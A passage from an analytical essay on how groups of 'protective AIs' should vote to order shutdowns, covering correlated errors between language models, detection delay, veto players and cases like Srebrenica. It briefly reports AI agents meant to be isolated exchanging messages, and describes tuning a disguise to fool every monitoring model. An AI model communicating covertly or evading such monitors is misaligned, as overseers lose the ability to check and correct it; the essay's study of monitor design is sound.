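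Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. An applicant needed to be picked by only one firm to get an interview, so with 20 firms this is a one-of-twenty rule. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Part of this gap reflects sensible agreement about weak candidates, and some firms happened to use the same model. Even so, the result shows that a very permissive rule can leave many cases without a single vote in favour.

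Faulty answer keys make models seem to share more mistakes than they do. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of those seven the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. But many shared errors are genuine, and the models may show no sign of doubt. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to science questions, and that each model gave those answers consistently when asked repeatedly. The main comparison included only 12 such questions, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

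### Independently written programs

Software engineers argued about shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs for the same task, and the system uses the majority output. This should be highly reliable if the programs fail independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without communicating with each other. The programs used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

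Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as if their failures had been independent.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that some critics had misdescribed the experiment. They said they had tested only the hypothesis that failures are statistically independent, and had not tried to show that voting is useless. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) defended a more disciplined version of the method, in which rules keep the teams isolated and other requirements force their programs to differ. Such rules can stop teams from copying each other's mistakes, but they are less effective when the task itself leads separate teams to make the same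 mistake.

Language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) therefore repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems that write software, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the initial test. On a million further cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

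The task required the smallest circle that contains three given points. Most of the faults occurred because many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in programs in every language and from several coding tools.

Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three and raising the share of flawless results from 56% to 68%. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one exceptionally bad program with 10,469 failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting removed the worst outcomes, since no group of three failed more than 419 times, but it did not remove the mistake the programs had in common. Voting among five protective AIs could likewise protect well against an error peculiar to one of them, but much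 less well against an error they all tend to make.

### Two frozen sensors

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The flight computers use this measurement to prevent a stall. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the official French investigation, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors. Water entered at least two of them and froze during the flight.

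In *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, Albright quotes the investigators' finding that two sensors froze in almost identical positions. This made the fault hard for a voting system to detect. A computer that trusts whichever two of three readings agree will accept two sensors stuck at the same value and reject a third that still works. The crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check its stall protection, which failed because the sensors were blocked, and then lost control. The investigators also blamed the crew's lack of training in such checks.

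Two-of-three voting protects against one bad sensor, but at Perpignan a single rinse had affected two sensors of the same type. A fourth sensor of that type might have frozen too if it had been exposed to the same water. A different kind of measurement would have been more useful, such as an estimate of the angle of attack from the aircraft's speed and weight.

### How much diversity helps

Choosing protective AIs from different developers has only a small measured effect on how often they make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company picked the same wrong option 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and that a shared underlying architecture added about 8 points. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different ones. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet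 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each developer left seven judges, which together were worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the full panel. After adjusting for the models' ability and the task, Li and Hai detected no difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families.

A treaty that required each protective AI to come from a different country might therefore reduce shared errors less than intended, though it could still prevent one government or company from controlling the group. Designers would do better to measure how strongly candidate systems' errors are correlated and choose systems that fail on different cases. Halving the average correlation in Kohli's panel to 0.20 would raise its number of effective votes from 2.2 to about 3.5.

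Separate training data might reduce the correlation more, because companies draw on much of the same public text. No study described here changed only the training data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Changing how the models reason has had mixed results. When Kohli's judges were asked to reason step by step, the correlation between their votes rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel became less accurate. In Li and Hai's experiment, reasoning reduced the latent correlation between open-weight models on fact checking and truthfulness by 0.1 to 0.2, but made no clear difference for the eight commercial models. Rewording the instructions barely changed the correlation in Kohli's panel, and using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which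 covers twelve models and 224 problems, separately measures how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs.

Giving each AI separate evidence is more promising, but none of these experiments tested it. Li and Hai's models all read the same text about each case, and so did Kohli's judges. If the evidence were divided, each AI would have less information, and some might miss releases they could have detected with all of it.

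Any of these measures would be weaker if the members could influence each other unnoticed. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from each other had been exchanging messages. Designers would have to test the isolation even if they did not suspect deliberate collusion.

### From benchmark questions to rare catastrophes

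The experiments are good reason not to assume by default that AI systems make errors independently, and it would be surprising if protective AIs built with similar methods shared no errors. The exact numbers are much less likely to apply to protective AIs.

Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes a very large number of trials. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. If each of the five AIs in the laboratory case independently misses 10% of releases, all five miss the same release once in 100,000. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300,000 real releases with no joint misses. Simulated releases are easier to produce, but they contain only the tricks their designers thought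 of.

Someone planning a release could also raise the correlation deliberately, by testing a disguise on several publicly available models and changing it until it fooled them all. The correlation on such a case could be close to 1, even if the same AIs' correlation was low on ordinary outbreaks. On the other hand, the models in the main voting experiments gave quick verdicts on short texts, whereas protective AIs could spend days gathering evidence and might catch mistakes that a quick verdict would miss.

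Kim and colleagues' results suggest that more capable models will make more similar mistakes, and Li and Hai's results for commercial models offer some support for this. On cases that the models should have rejected, their average latent correlation was 0.78 for truthfulness and 0.90 for fact checking, although these averages come from only ten and three pairs of models, respectively. But more capable models should also make fewer mistakes, which could make a group safer even if its votes became more redundant. If any member can order a shutdown and each misses 1% of releases, for example, the group misses at most 1%, however correlated the members are.

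Correlations measured between today's models imply widely different false-alarm rates for the group. Suppose each of the five AIs has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a shutdown requires all five votes. In Li and Hai's model, the group's false-alarm rate is about 0.07% with a latent correlation of 0.24 and 3.5%, nearly fifty times as high, with one of 0.85. Both correlations are within the range they measured between open-weight models. If one case in a thousand is a real release, even the lower rate would produce roughly one false alarm for every release.

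## How long each rule takes to act

A correct decision to close the laboratory does little good if it comes after the pathogen has spread. Under a k-of-n rule, the group acts when the k-th vote in favour arrives, so a higher threshold means a longer wait unless all the votes arrive together.

Suppose there is a release and all five AIs will eventually vote for a shutdown. Each takes an hour to respond on average, independently of the others, and the response times follow an exponential distribution. An AI that has not voted yet is then equally likely to vote in the next minute however long it has already taken. While j AIs have still to vote, votes arrive j times as fast as they would from one AI, so the next one takes 1/j hours on average. The first vote takes 1/5 of an hour, the second another 1/4, and so on. The average wait for the k-th vote, in hours, is therefore

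1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1).

The table also shows how often the group closes the laboratory within two hours. By then each AI has responded with probability 1 − e⁻², or 86%, and the binomial formula gives the probability that at least k of the n AIs have responded.

| Votes needed (k) | Average wait in hours | Closed within two hours if all five will vote for it | Closed within two hours if each AI detects 90% of releases |
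|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 98% | 92% |
| 4 | 1.28 | 86% | 69% |
| 5 | 2.28 | 48% | 29% |

The fifth vote alone adds an hour, because the group is then waiting for a single AI. The gap between majority and unanimity widens in larger groups. With a hundred AIs, a majority takes about 0.7 hours and unanimity takes about 5.2 hours.

These differences come from the spread of the response times. If every AI took exactly an hour, all five rules would take an hour. If the times were spread evenly between 30 and 90 minutes, the average wait would range only from 40 minutes for one vote to 80 minutes for five. A shared cause of delay, such as an overloaded network, would also narrow the gap between the rules, because it would delay all the votes at once.

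If the AIs were asked one after another, unanimity would take five hours on average instead of 2.28. *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Koh, 2005) works out when an organisation should nevertheless review a project in sequence. After each review, the organisation accepts the project, rejects it or pays for another review. The more a review costs, the narrower the range of results that justifies another. A minimum number of reviews is always needed before either verdict is possible, and Koh recommends holding those simultaneously if delay is costly. His argument for reviewing in sequence depends on the value of managers' time. Running a protective AI unnecessarily would do far less harm than an extra hour of an epidemic, so all five should start at once.

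### Deadlines and silent members

A deadline lowers the detection rate. An AI that would recognise 90% of releases, but responds within two hours only 86% of the time, votes for a shutdown before the deadline in 78% of releases. Under majority rule the group then misses 7.6% of releases, compared with 0.86% if it could wait indefinitely. Some mistaken votes also arrive too late to count, so each AI's false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 8.6%. With β = 1, the best threshold under Sah's formula falls from three votes to two. Designers who set k from trials without a time limit would therefore tend to set it too high for an emergency.

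The threshold falls because a k-of-n rule counts a missing answer as a vote against, although a missing answer is much weaker evidence. Suppose two of five AIs have voted for a shutdown when the deadline arrives. If the other three have voted against, the odds of a release are a ninth of their starting value. If the other three haven't answered, and their slowness is unrelated to whether there is a release, the odds are 81 times their starting value. The rule treats both cases the same. Counting missing answers as votes for a shutdown would be the opposite mistake.

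Under unanimity, one slow member can determine the group's speed. If one of the five AIs takes ten hours on average to vote and the others still take one, the average wait for five votes rises from 2.3 hours to 10.3, while the wait for three rises only from 0.78 to 1.03. If that AI is offline, a majority takes 1.08 hours on average, but unanimity is impossible, so its absence in effect vetoes the shutdown. If each AI is offline 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is offline 23% of the time, but the three or more needed to block a majority are offline together only about 0.1% of the time.

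Engineers who build real-time control systems have the same difficulty with replicas, which are duplicate computers that perform the same calculation. In *On Voting Strategies for Loosely Synchronized Dependable Real-Time Systems*, Aysan, Dobrin and colleagues point out that if a voter waits for every replica, one late replica delays the output. An existing method instead gives an output as soon as a majority of the replicas have delivered the same value. It works as long as few replicas are late, but it cannot detect when too many are. Their own method first checks whether enough outputs have arrived within a set time window, then compares the values. If it finds no agreement, it gives a warning instead of an output, since this may be safer than a wrong output. For the five AIs, a warning that only two had replied would at least distinguish a communications failure from a considered refusal.

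### The time it takes to gather evidence

Each AI spends part of its response time collecting evidence, and it needs more evidence to make fewer mistakes. The standard treatment of this problem is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in 1943. The observer updates the odds between two hypotheses after each observation and stops once the odds have moved far enough in either direction.

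Suppose an AI receives one reading an hour, such as an index of unusual hospital admissions. As in the earlier example of a noisy signal, the readings average 0 without a release and 1 with one, and their standard deviation is 1. A reading of x adds x − 0.5 to the logarithm of the odds of a release. Wald's test adds up these amounts and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. For error rates of 10% each way, the AI votes for a shutdown if the total reaches ln 9, or about 2.2, and against one if it reaches −2.2.

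If there is a release, the total rises by an average of 0.5 per reading. It ends near 2.2 in 90% of cases and near −2.2 in the other 10%, which averages 1.76, so the test takes about 3.5 readings on average. This ignores how far the total overshoots the boundary. The test takes about 9 readings for error rates of 1% and about 14 for 0.1%. An AI that fixed the number of readings in advance would need 7 for error rates of 10%, 22 for 1% and 39 for 0.1%. No test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average than Wald's, because Wald's stops early when the evidence is clear.

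Wald's test assumes that the release either has or has not happened when the readings begin. Protective AIs would more often be watching for a release that could start at any moment, a problem statisticians call quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the methods. The best known, CUSUM, keeps the same running total as Wald's test but resets it to zero whenever it would become negative, so months of reassuring readings cannot cancel out the first signs of a release. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level.

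In one illustration, the average of a noisy signal rises from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th observation, a change too small to see in a plot of the data. With an alarm level of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. A level of 1 would have detected it much sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at the 112th observation.

When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately

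ln(average number of observations between false alarms) / D,

where D is the average amount that one observation adds to the log-odds after the change. For the hourly readings D is 0.5. An AI that may raise one false alarm a year would therefore take about 18 hours to detect a release, and each tenfold reduction in false alarms would add another 4.6 hours. Better evidence shortens the delay much more than a looser standard does. Doubling D would halve the delay, while tolerating ten false alarms a year instead of one would cut it by only a quarter.

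### Acting on the k-th alarm

If each AI's alarm threshold stays fixed, raising k can only slow the group down. Dandach, Carli and Bullo (2010) proved this in *Accuracy and Decision Time for Sequential Decision Aggregation* for groups that act as soon as enough members agree. But a designer who requires more votes can let each AI raise the alarm on weaker evidence, and the group may then act sooner than one with a lower k and stricter thresholds.

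Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, compared two ways of counting alarms from detectors that each run CUSUM. In the first, an alarm counts permanently once a detector has raised it. For a given rate of false alarms by the whole group, the detection delay is the same for every k, to a first approximation. In the second, k detectors must be above their alarm levels at the same moment, and the delay falls in proportion to 1/k. Several independent detectors are so unlikely to be wrong at once that each can use an alarm level 1/k as high. For the five AIs, with hourly readings and one false shutdown a year, the formula gives delays of about 18 hours if a shutdown requires one vote, 6 if it requires three and 3.6 if it requires all five.

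A vote for a shutdown should lapse when the evidence behind it fades. Otherwise, mistaken votes from different months accumulate until they reach the threshold, and the designers have to make every AI more cautious about voting to prevent this.

The advantage of a high k has limits. The formula applies as false alarms become extremely rare, and Fellouris and colleagues mention an argument that in practice a threshold of about half the detectors sure to see the change may be faster. The formula also assumes that the AIs' errors are independent, but a shared error could push all five above low alarm levels at once. The threshold k must not exceed the number of members that can see the threat. If only two AIs have data that would reveal a release, a three-vote rule has to wait until a third votes for a shutdown by mistake, which could take years. If some members may be corrupt, k must also be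 larger than their number, or they could trigger false alarms by themselves.

The case for acting on the first alarm is stronger when the signs of a threat reach members at different times. *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection* (2008) covers detectors that each send a single message to raise the alarm. If the aim is to react to the earliest change at any detector, acting on the first message is asymptotically as good as sending all the data to one place. This rule would suit a pathogen release that shows up in one city's hospitals a week before anywhere else. If all five AIs could see the release in the same genetic database, a higher threshold would be more suitable.

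Dandach and colleagues compared the speed and accuracy of two voting rules in simulated groups of up to 61 members, each running Wald's test with error rates of 10%. One rule follows the first vote, whether for or against, and the other follows the majority. As the group grew, the first-vote rule came close to deciding after a single observation. Under majority rule, the decision time levelled off and the error rate fell exponentially.

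They then adjusted the members' caution so that both rules made equally many errors, and compared their speed. With a group error rate of 10%, the first-vote rule was faster in small groups and majority rule was faster from nine members up. With an error rate of 5%, majority rule was faster from five members up. For very high accuracy, majority rule was faster at every group size, because the first-vote rule leaves each member to gather nearly all the necessary evidence by itself. The simulated members received independent information and shared no errors, so the exact switching points would not apply to real AIs. But with real AIs, too, letting one member decide would probably save less time as the required accuracy rises.

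### From delay to damage

How much a delay costs depends on how fast the threat grows. Consider a self-copying program that doubles the number of computers it has infected every hour, while the five AIs take an hour each on average to vote for shutting down the network it uses. Unanimity takes 2.28 hours on average, and in exactly that time the infection would grow 4.9-fold. The average growth is much larger, 9.1-fold, because occasional long waits do most of the damage. With a growth rate of g per hour, which is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, the average growth by the k-th vote is

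n/(n − g) × (n − 1)/(n − 1 − g) × … × (n − k + 1)/(n − k + 1 − g).

This gives 1.2-fold growth when one vote is required, 1.4 for two, 1.8 for three, 2.8 for four and 9.1 for five. Unanimity allows five times as many infections as a majority, although it takes only about three times as long. If the doubling time were 40 minutes, g would be slightly above 1 and the average growth under unanimity would be infinite. A real infection runs out of computers to infect, so in practice the infinite average means only that the rare slow votes would often end with nearly every computer infected.

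For a pathogen that doubles every three days, by contrast, the same response times let infections grow by only 0.8% while three AIs vote and by 2.2% while all five do. That difference hardly matters compared with the rules' error rates.

For threats that unfold over seconds, such as a failure spreading through a power grid, the AIs would have to vote within seconds. The table of waits applies to any unit of time, so if each AI took a second on average and the grid could survive for two, a unanimity rule would act in time in only 48% of cases. People could not review such a decision before it took effect, so the designers would have to decide in advance what the AIs may do. At the other extreme, a government might spend years stockpiling weapons. A delay of hours for voting is then irrelevant, and the group should use the time to gather evidence and vote again. But a slow threat can still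 contain a short deadline. A weapons programme may take a decade, yet there may be only hours between the discovery that a pathogen is leaving the building and the last moment when closing the building would help.

### Fast votes and slow evidence

Software answers quickly, so waiting for a fifth vote would usually add little delay to the voting itself. If each AI took a minute on average to weigh evidence it already had, a majority would take 47 seconds and unanimity 2 minutes 17 seconds. The extra minute and a half would matter against a cyberattack but not against an epidemic.

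How often observations arrive limits how soon an AI can detect a change in the physical world. Xie and colleagues note that the 60 observations in their illustration would take one second at 60 a second and two months at one a day. If the hospitals still reported once a day, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster would detect the change no sooner.

The threshold also matters again when evidence is slow and each AI waits for its own. Suppose the five AIs order separate laboratory tests to keep their errors independent, and each result takes a day on average, with the same exponential spread. The average wait is 0.78 days for three votes and 2.28 days for five. A pathogen that doubles every three days would grow 1.2-fold on average during the first wait and 1.8-fold during the second. If all five AIs used one shared test, the threshold would make almost no difference to the delay, but an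 error in that test could mislead them all. Designers who want independent evidence therefore have to accept some delay, which is longest under unanimity.

The delay from human approval could outweigh everything above. If officials took eight hours to confirm each shutdown, the number of people infected by a pathogen with a three-day doubling time would grow by 8%, and the number of computers infected by the self-copying program would grow 256-fold. Lowering k from five to three would save 90 seconds if the AIs voted in a minute each. If the votes arrived hours or days apart, officials could save far more time by starting their review at the first vote instead of the last.

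## Veto players and disagreement about aims

The delays in the previous section all come from members that would eventually vote the same way. Protective AIs that answer to different states might never agree, however long they wait and however good their evidence is, because an outcome that suits one state can hurt another. Error rates are little help in predicting such votes. A prediction requires knowing each member's aims, what it would get if the group did nothing, and whether the group can act without it.

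The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of lawmaking around veto players. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as an individual or group that must agree before a policy can change. A party in a coalition government is a veto player if the government would fall without it. A member of a k-of-n group is a veto player only under unanimity, since at lower thresholds blocking an action takes more than one objection.

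### The changes that every member would accept

In Tsebelis's model, each player has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and prefers policies closer to that point. The status quo is the policy that stays in place if the players don't agree on a change. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that could defeat it the winset of the status quo, and uses the size of that set to measure how easily policy can change.

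Suppose three neighbouring states each have a protective AI, and the three AIs jointly decide how much high-risk virus research the region's laboratories may do. Zero means none and 1 means last year's amount. The AIs' ideal levels are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the current level is 0.6. The first AI would accept anything lower. The second would accept levels between 0.4 and 0.6, and the third only levels between 0.6 and 1.2. No new level satisfies all three, so a unanimity rule allows no change. If two votes are enough, the first two AIs can move the level to anything between 0.4 and 0.6.

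Now suppose the research has got out of control and has reached a disastrous level of 1.5. The first two AIs would accept any lower level, and the third would accept any level between 0.3 and 1.5. All three would therefore accept any level in that range, so requiring unanimity no longer rules out a reduction.

They must still agree on which level to adopt. If one AI can make a single final offer, it will choose the level it likes best among those the others would accept. The first AI would propose just above 0.3, the second 0.5 and the third 0.9. Tsebelis (2000) calls this power agenda control in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. Under unanimity, the effects of agenda control would outlast the emergency, because at least one AI would block any change from a level between the lowest and highest ideal points. If the group settled on 0.9, the third AI would block every later reduction,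 and if it settled just above 0.3, the first would block every increase.

A group that could vote only on a complete ban would have a worse problem, because it could reject the ban even when all its members recognised the disaster. The third AI's ideal is 0.6 from the disastrous level but 0.9 from a ban, so it would vote against the ban even though it thinks there is far too much research.

### Number, distance and cohesion

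Adding a veto player never makes change easier, because the newcomer must also consent, but it doesn't always make change harder. In the example, the AI with the ideal level of 0.5 could lose its veto without changing what the other two can agree on. An AI prefers a proposal to the status quo if its ideal point is on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the two. If 0.2 and 0.9 are both on that side, so is every point between them, including 0.5. Tsebelis says the outer players absorb the middle one, and he extended the result to policies with several dimensions.

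A treaty could therefore give vetoes to twenty states instead of two without creating more deadlock over aims, provided the other eighteen had ideal points between those two. Absorption does not prevent mistakes, however, and twenty fallible AIs that must all agree would still miss more releases than any one of them would alone.

The distance between the AIs' ideal levels matters more than the number of AIs. If the third AI's ideal were 1.2 instead of 0.9, the range of levels that all three prefer to 1.5 would shrink to between 0.9 and 1.5. If its ideal were 1.5, it would block any reduction, however many other members wanted one.

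The effect of cohesion, the similarity of views within a veto player that is itself a group, depends on the group's voting rule. Suppose a cabinet decides how a state's AI will vote. If it decides by simple majority and the policy has several dimensions, internal disagreement can make change easier, because different majorities can form and one of them may accept a proposal that a united cabinet would refuse. If the cabinet needs more than a simple majority, disagreement makes change harder. For example, suppose four of five ministers must agree to any reduction from 0.65. If all five want 0.5, they will accept anything between 0.35 and 0.65. If they instead want 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, they will accept only levels between 0.55 and 0.65, because the minister who wants 0.6 has to agree too.

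Absent or permanently hostile members also raise the effective threshold. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Parliament, where some decisions need the votes of more than half of all members. If a quarter are absent, these decisions need two thirds of those present, and if half are absent, even unanimity among the rest is barely enough. Parties that vote against every government have a similar effect. In a group of five protective AIs with a threshold of four, one AI that opposed every intervention on principle would give each of the other four a veto.

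The evidence for the theory comes mostly from ordinary legislation. Tsebelis found that European governments with more veto players passed fewer significant labour laws. He also pointed to the European Community, which agreed in 1987 to decide many questions by a qualified majority of governments instead of unanimity, and then completed its single market within five years. The governments presumably gave up their vetoes because they wanted the single market, so that shared aim may explain some of the speed.

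The political scientist David Mayhew found that the United States passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party controlled both, which seemed to contradict Tsebelis's theory. Tsebelis replied that the Senate's rules effectively require 60 of 100 votes for major laws, so the opposing party nearly always has a veto. His answer is plausible, but it shows how much the theory depends on correctly identifying who has a veto.

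Ganghof (2003), in a review of this research, considers veto explanations plausible from the outset, since people who can block a policy will use that power to further their interests. But to test such an explanation, a researcher has to know those interests independently of the votes. Designers of protective AIs would have the same difficulty, because a vote against a shutdown does not reveal why the AI cast it.

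### When the status quo is the danger

Tsebelis wrote that whether it is good or bad for policy to be hard to change depends on whether one likes the status quo. He preferred the term "default solution" to "status quo", because failure to agree may lead to something worse than the existing policy. A veto over closing a laboratory is therefore a safeguard only if the laboratory is safe.

A severe enough threat ends deadlock, as in the example's move from 0.6 to 1.5, only if the members agree that the threat exists and that it is bad for them. Suppose the third AI relies on its own state's reports that the level of research is 0.8, when it is really 1.5. It will then want slightly more research and block any reduction. An inspection that all three trusted might change its vote. But if its state wants the level to be 1.5, perhaps because it is secretly developing weapons, an inspection would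 not change the AI's vote, because the AI already knows the true level.

Even when every member recognises a threat, they may be slow to agree on a response, because each can hold out for the remedy it prefers. Suppose the third AI's daily loss equals the distance between the actual level and its ideal of 0.9, and that any agreement will last until day 100. At 1.5 it loses 0.6 a day. If it accepts 0.5 immediately, it loses 0.4 a day for 100 days, or 40 in total. If it expects the others to accept 0.9 within 66 days, it does better to wait. A more painful disaster would shorten the standoff. If the third AI lost 6 a day at the disastrous level, it would hold out for only six days. But this depends on the member's own loss, so one whose state suffers little from a pandemic can hold out when its neighbours cannot.

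### The cost to dissenters and the cost of agreement

If vetoes can be so dangerous, a group needs a good reason to grant them. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave one in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they relate two expected costs to the share of the group that must agree. The first is the cost that other people's decisions impose on an individual. It falls as the required share rises, and reaches zero at unanimity if nobody consents to being harmed. The second is the time and effort of reaching a decision. It rises with the required share, and rises steeply near unanimity because the last few people can demand a lot in return for their consent. The best rule minimises the sum of the two. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they treat the second cost as the only rational economic justification for requiring less than unanimity.

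Suppose five AIs each take an average of an hour to vote, and exactly k of them support a decision. Each member is equally likely to be among the 5 − k dissenters, and the decision harms each dissenter as much as H hours of delay would. Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 votes then spares each member an average harm equivalent to H/5 hours of delay, but adds an average of 1/(5 − k) hours to the wait. Four votes are therefore better than three if H is more than 2.5, and unanimity is better than four if H is more than 5. These figures are too favorable to unanimity, because they assume that the fifth member will agree after an hour or so. If it bargains for a week, H has to be in the hundreds for unanimity to be better.

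The strongest argument for unanimity is that it protects minorities. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains that Buchanan compared politics with a market, where an exchange happens only if every party agrees. Any threshold below unanimity allows some people to impose burdens on others without their consent. If four powerful states could order the destruction of a fifth state's power grid because their AIs thought the fifth state might be running a dangerous program, that state would have good reason to want a veto. Without one, it might also refuse to join the group or share its evidence.

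But a veto protects whoever holds it, whether or not they are vulnerable. Tsebelis quotes Montesquieu's defence of a separate legislative chamber for the aristocracy, a minority distinguished by birth, wealth or honours, on the grounds that most resolutions would otherwise go against them.

Unanimity also protects people only from the group's actions, not from its failure to act. If a pathogen is escaping from a laboratory across a border, a state that vetoes the laboratory's closure imposes an epidemic on neighbours who never consented to it. Buchanan and Tullock recognised that such harm can persist when a group fails to act together. In their framework, the neighbours could compensate the laboratory's state for closing it, and both sides would gain. States might negotiate such a deal before a crisis, but hardly in the few hours before the pathogen spreads. Weitzman's supermajority rule,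 which weighs the losses on both sides, would give the minority some protection without letting one state block action.

### The two keys at Srebrenica

In April 1993 the UN Security Council declared the Bosnian town of Srebrenica a safe area. Bosnian Serb forces captured it on 11 July 1995 and then murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys. The UN had about 150 lightly armed Dutch soldiers available to fight some 2,000 Serb troops with tanks and artillery. The peacekeepers' main hope was NATO air power.

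Air strikes required the consent of both the UN force commander and NATO's commander in southern Europe. This arrangement, known as the dual key, was in effect a two-of-two rule. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015), former decision-makers who met in The Hague twenty years later agreed that the cumbersome system had hampered an effective response. Joris Voorhoeve, a former Dutch defence minister, said that air power could have deterred the attacks on the safe areas, but that nobody had systematically threatened to use it before August 1995.

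Requests for help often failed before they reached NATO, so the two keys were only part of the problem. The Dutch commander asked several times for close air support, a limited attack on forces threatening his troops. FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone*, a chronology of the attack, lists a refusal on 8 July and a later request that the UN headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo approved before it went to a third headquarters in Zagreb. If three headquarters each independently approve 90% of justified requests, only 73% of those requests get all three approvals. NATO aircraft finally bombed Serb vehicles on the afternoon the town fell.

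In the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999), Kofi Annan, who had headed UN peacekeeping during the attack, gave four reasons for the reluctance. He and his colleagues feared that air strikes would make the UN a party to the war without the Security Council's authorisation. They did not know whether they could stop the strikes once they had started them. They expected the strikes to disrupt humanitarian aid, and they feared reprisals against peacekeepers. The last fear was realistic. General Rupert Smith's account, published by the National Security Archive, describes Bosnian Serbs taking UN staff hostage in response to air strikes and to prevent more.

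This pattern fits the theory of veto players quite well. The UN was responsible for the soldiers who could become hostages, so it had more to lose from an air strike than NATO did. However, some NATO members had soldiers on the ground and shared the UN's fears, so the division was not simply between the two organisations.

Poor information could also explain the outcome. UN officials in Sarajevo and Zagreb thought the Serbs wanted only the southern part of the enclave, so they may have underestimated the threat rather than disagreed about what to do. Annan reported that the UN had received no advance intelligence of the attack and that some of the commander's requests may never have reached his superiors. But poor information cannot explain the fall of Žepa, another safe area, later the same month. The Serbs announced their plans for it in advance, and Annan wrote that the international community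 lacked the capacity to do anything but accept its fall.

The success of NATO's large air campaign in August and September also does not prove that removing the UN's veto would have saved Srebrenica. By then the UN had changed its procedure for approving strikes, but it had also moved exposed peacekeepers out of reach and brought in a better-armed rapid reaction force, and a Croatian offensive had weakened the Serbs. The massacre had also made governments more willing to use force. If NATO had not needed UN approval in July, air support would probably have come sooner, but nobody can say whether it would have stopped the attack.

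### Vetoes in the Security Council

The UN Security Council combines a threshold with vetoes. A decision on anything other than procedure needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting against it. In May 2014, thirteen members voted to refer the war in Syria to the International Criminal Court, but Russia and China vetoed the referral. Russia was an ally of the Syrian government, so more evidence of atrocities was unlikely to change its vote. In February 2024, thirteen members voted for an immediate ceasefire in Gaza, but the United States, an ally of Israel, vetoed the resolution, arguing that it would endanger negotiations over a ceasefire and the release of hostages.

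In both cases, one or two members whose aims differed from the rest blocked a step that had more than enough votes. It is less clear how many people died because of the vetoes. A referral to the court might have changed little, since the Council referred the atrocities in Darfur to the same court in 2005, and Sudan's president, whom the court later charged with genocide, stayed in power until 2019. A ceasefire resolution might also have had no effect on the fighting. On the other hand, a count of vetoes leaves out the proposals that nobody put to a vote because they were certain to fail.

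The Council can also fail without a veto. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, it voted unanimously to cut its peacekeeping force there to 270. Abolishing the veto would not have helped the victims, because no majority was trying to protect them. In March 2011, Russia and China abstained, which let the Council authorise force to protect civilians in Libya. NATO's air strikes helped rebels overthrow the government, and the country later fell into civil war. Russia cited Libya when defending its vetoes on Syria. People still disagree about whether a veto on Libya would have prevented a war or allowed a massacre.

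Protective AIs that answer to rival powers could become deadlocked in the same way as the UN Security Council. Better detection would have made little difference to the Council's votes on Syria or Gaza, where members mostly disagreed about what to do. A state could likewise instruct its AI to veto action against an ally, however strong the evidence. If the other members then acted outside the group, as states have sometimes done when they expected a veto in the Council, the vote would no longer protect against mistaken action either.

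### A submarine in the Cuban missile crisis

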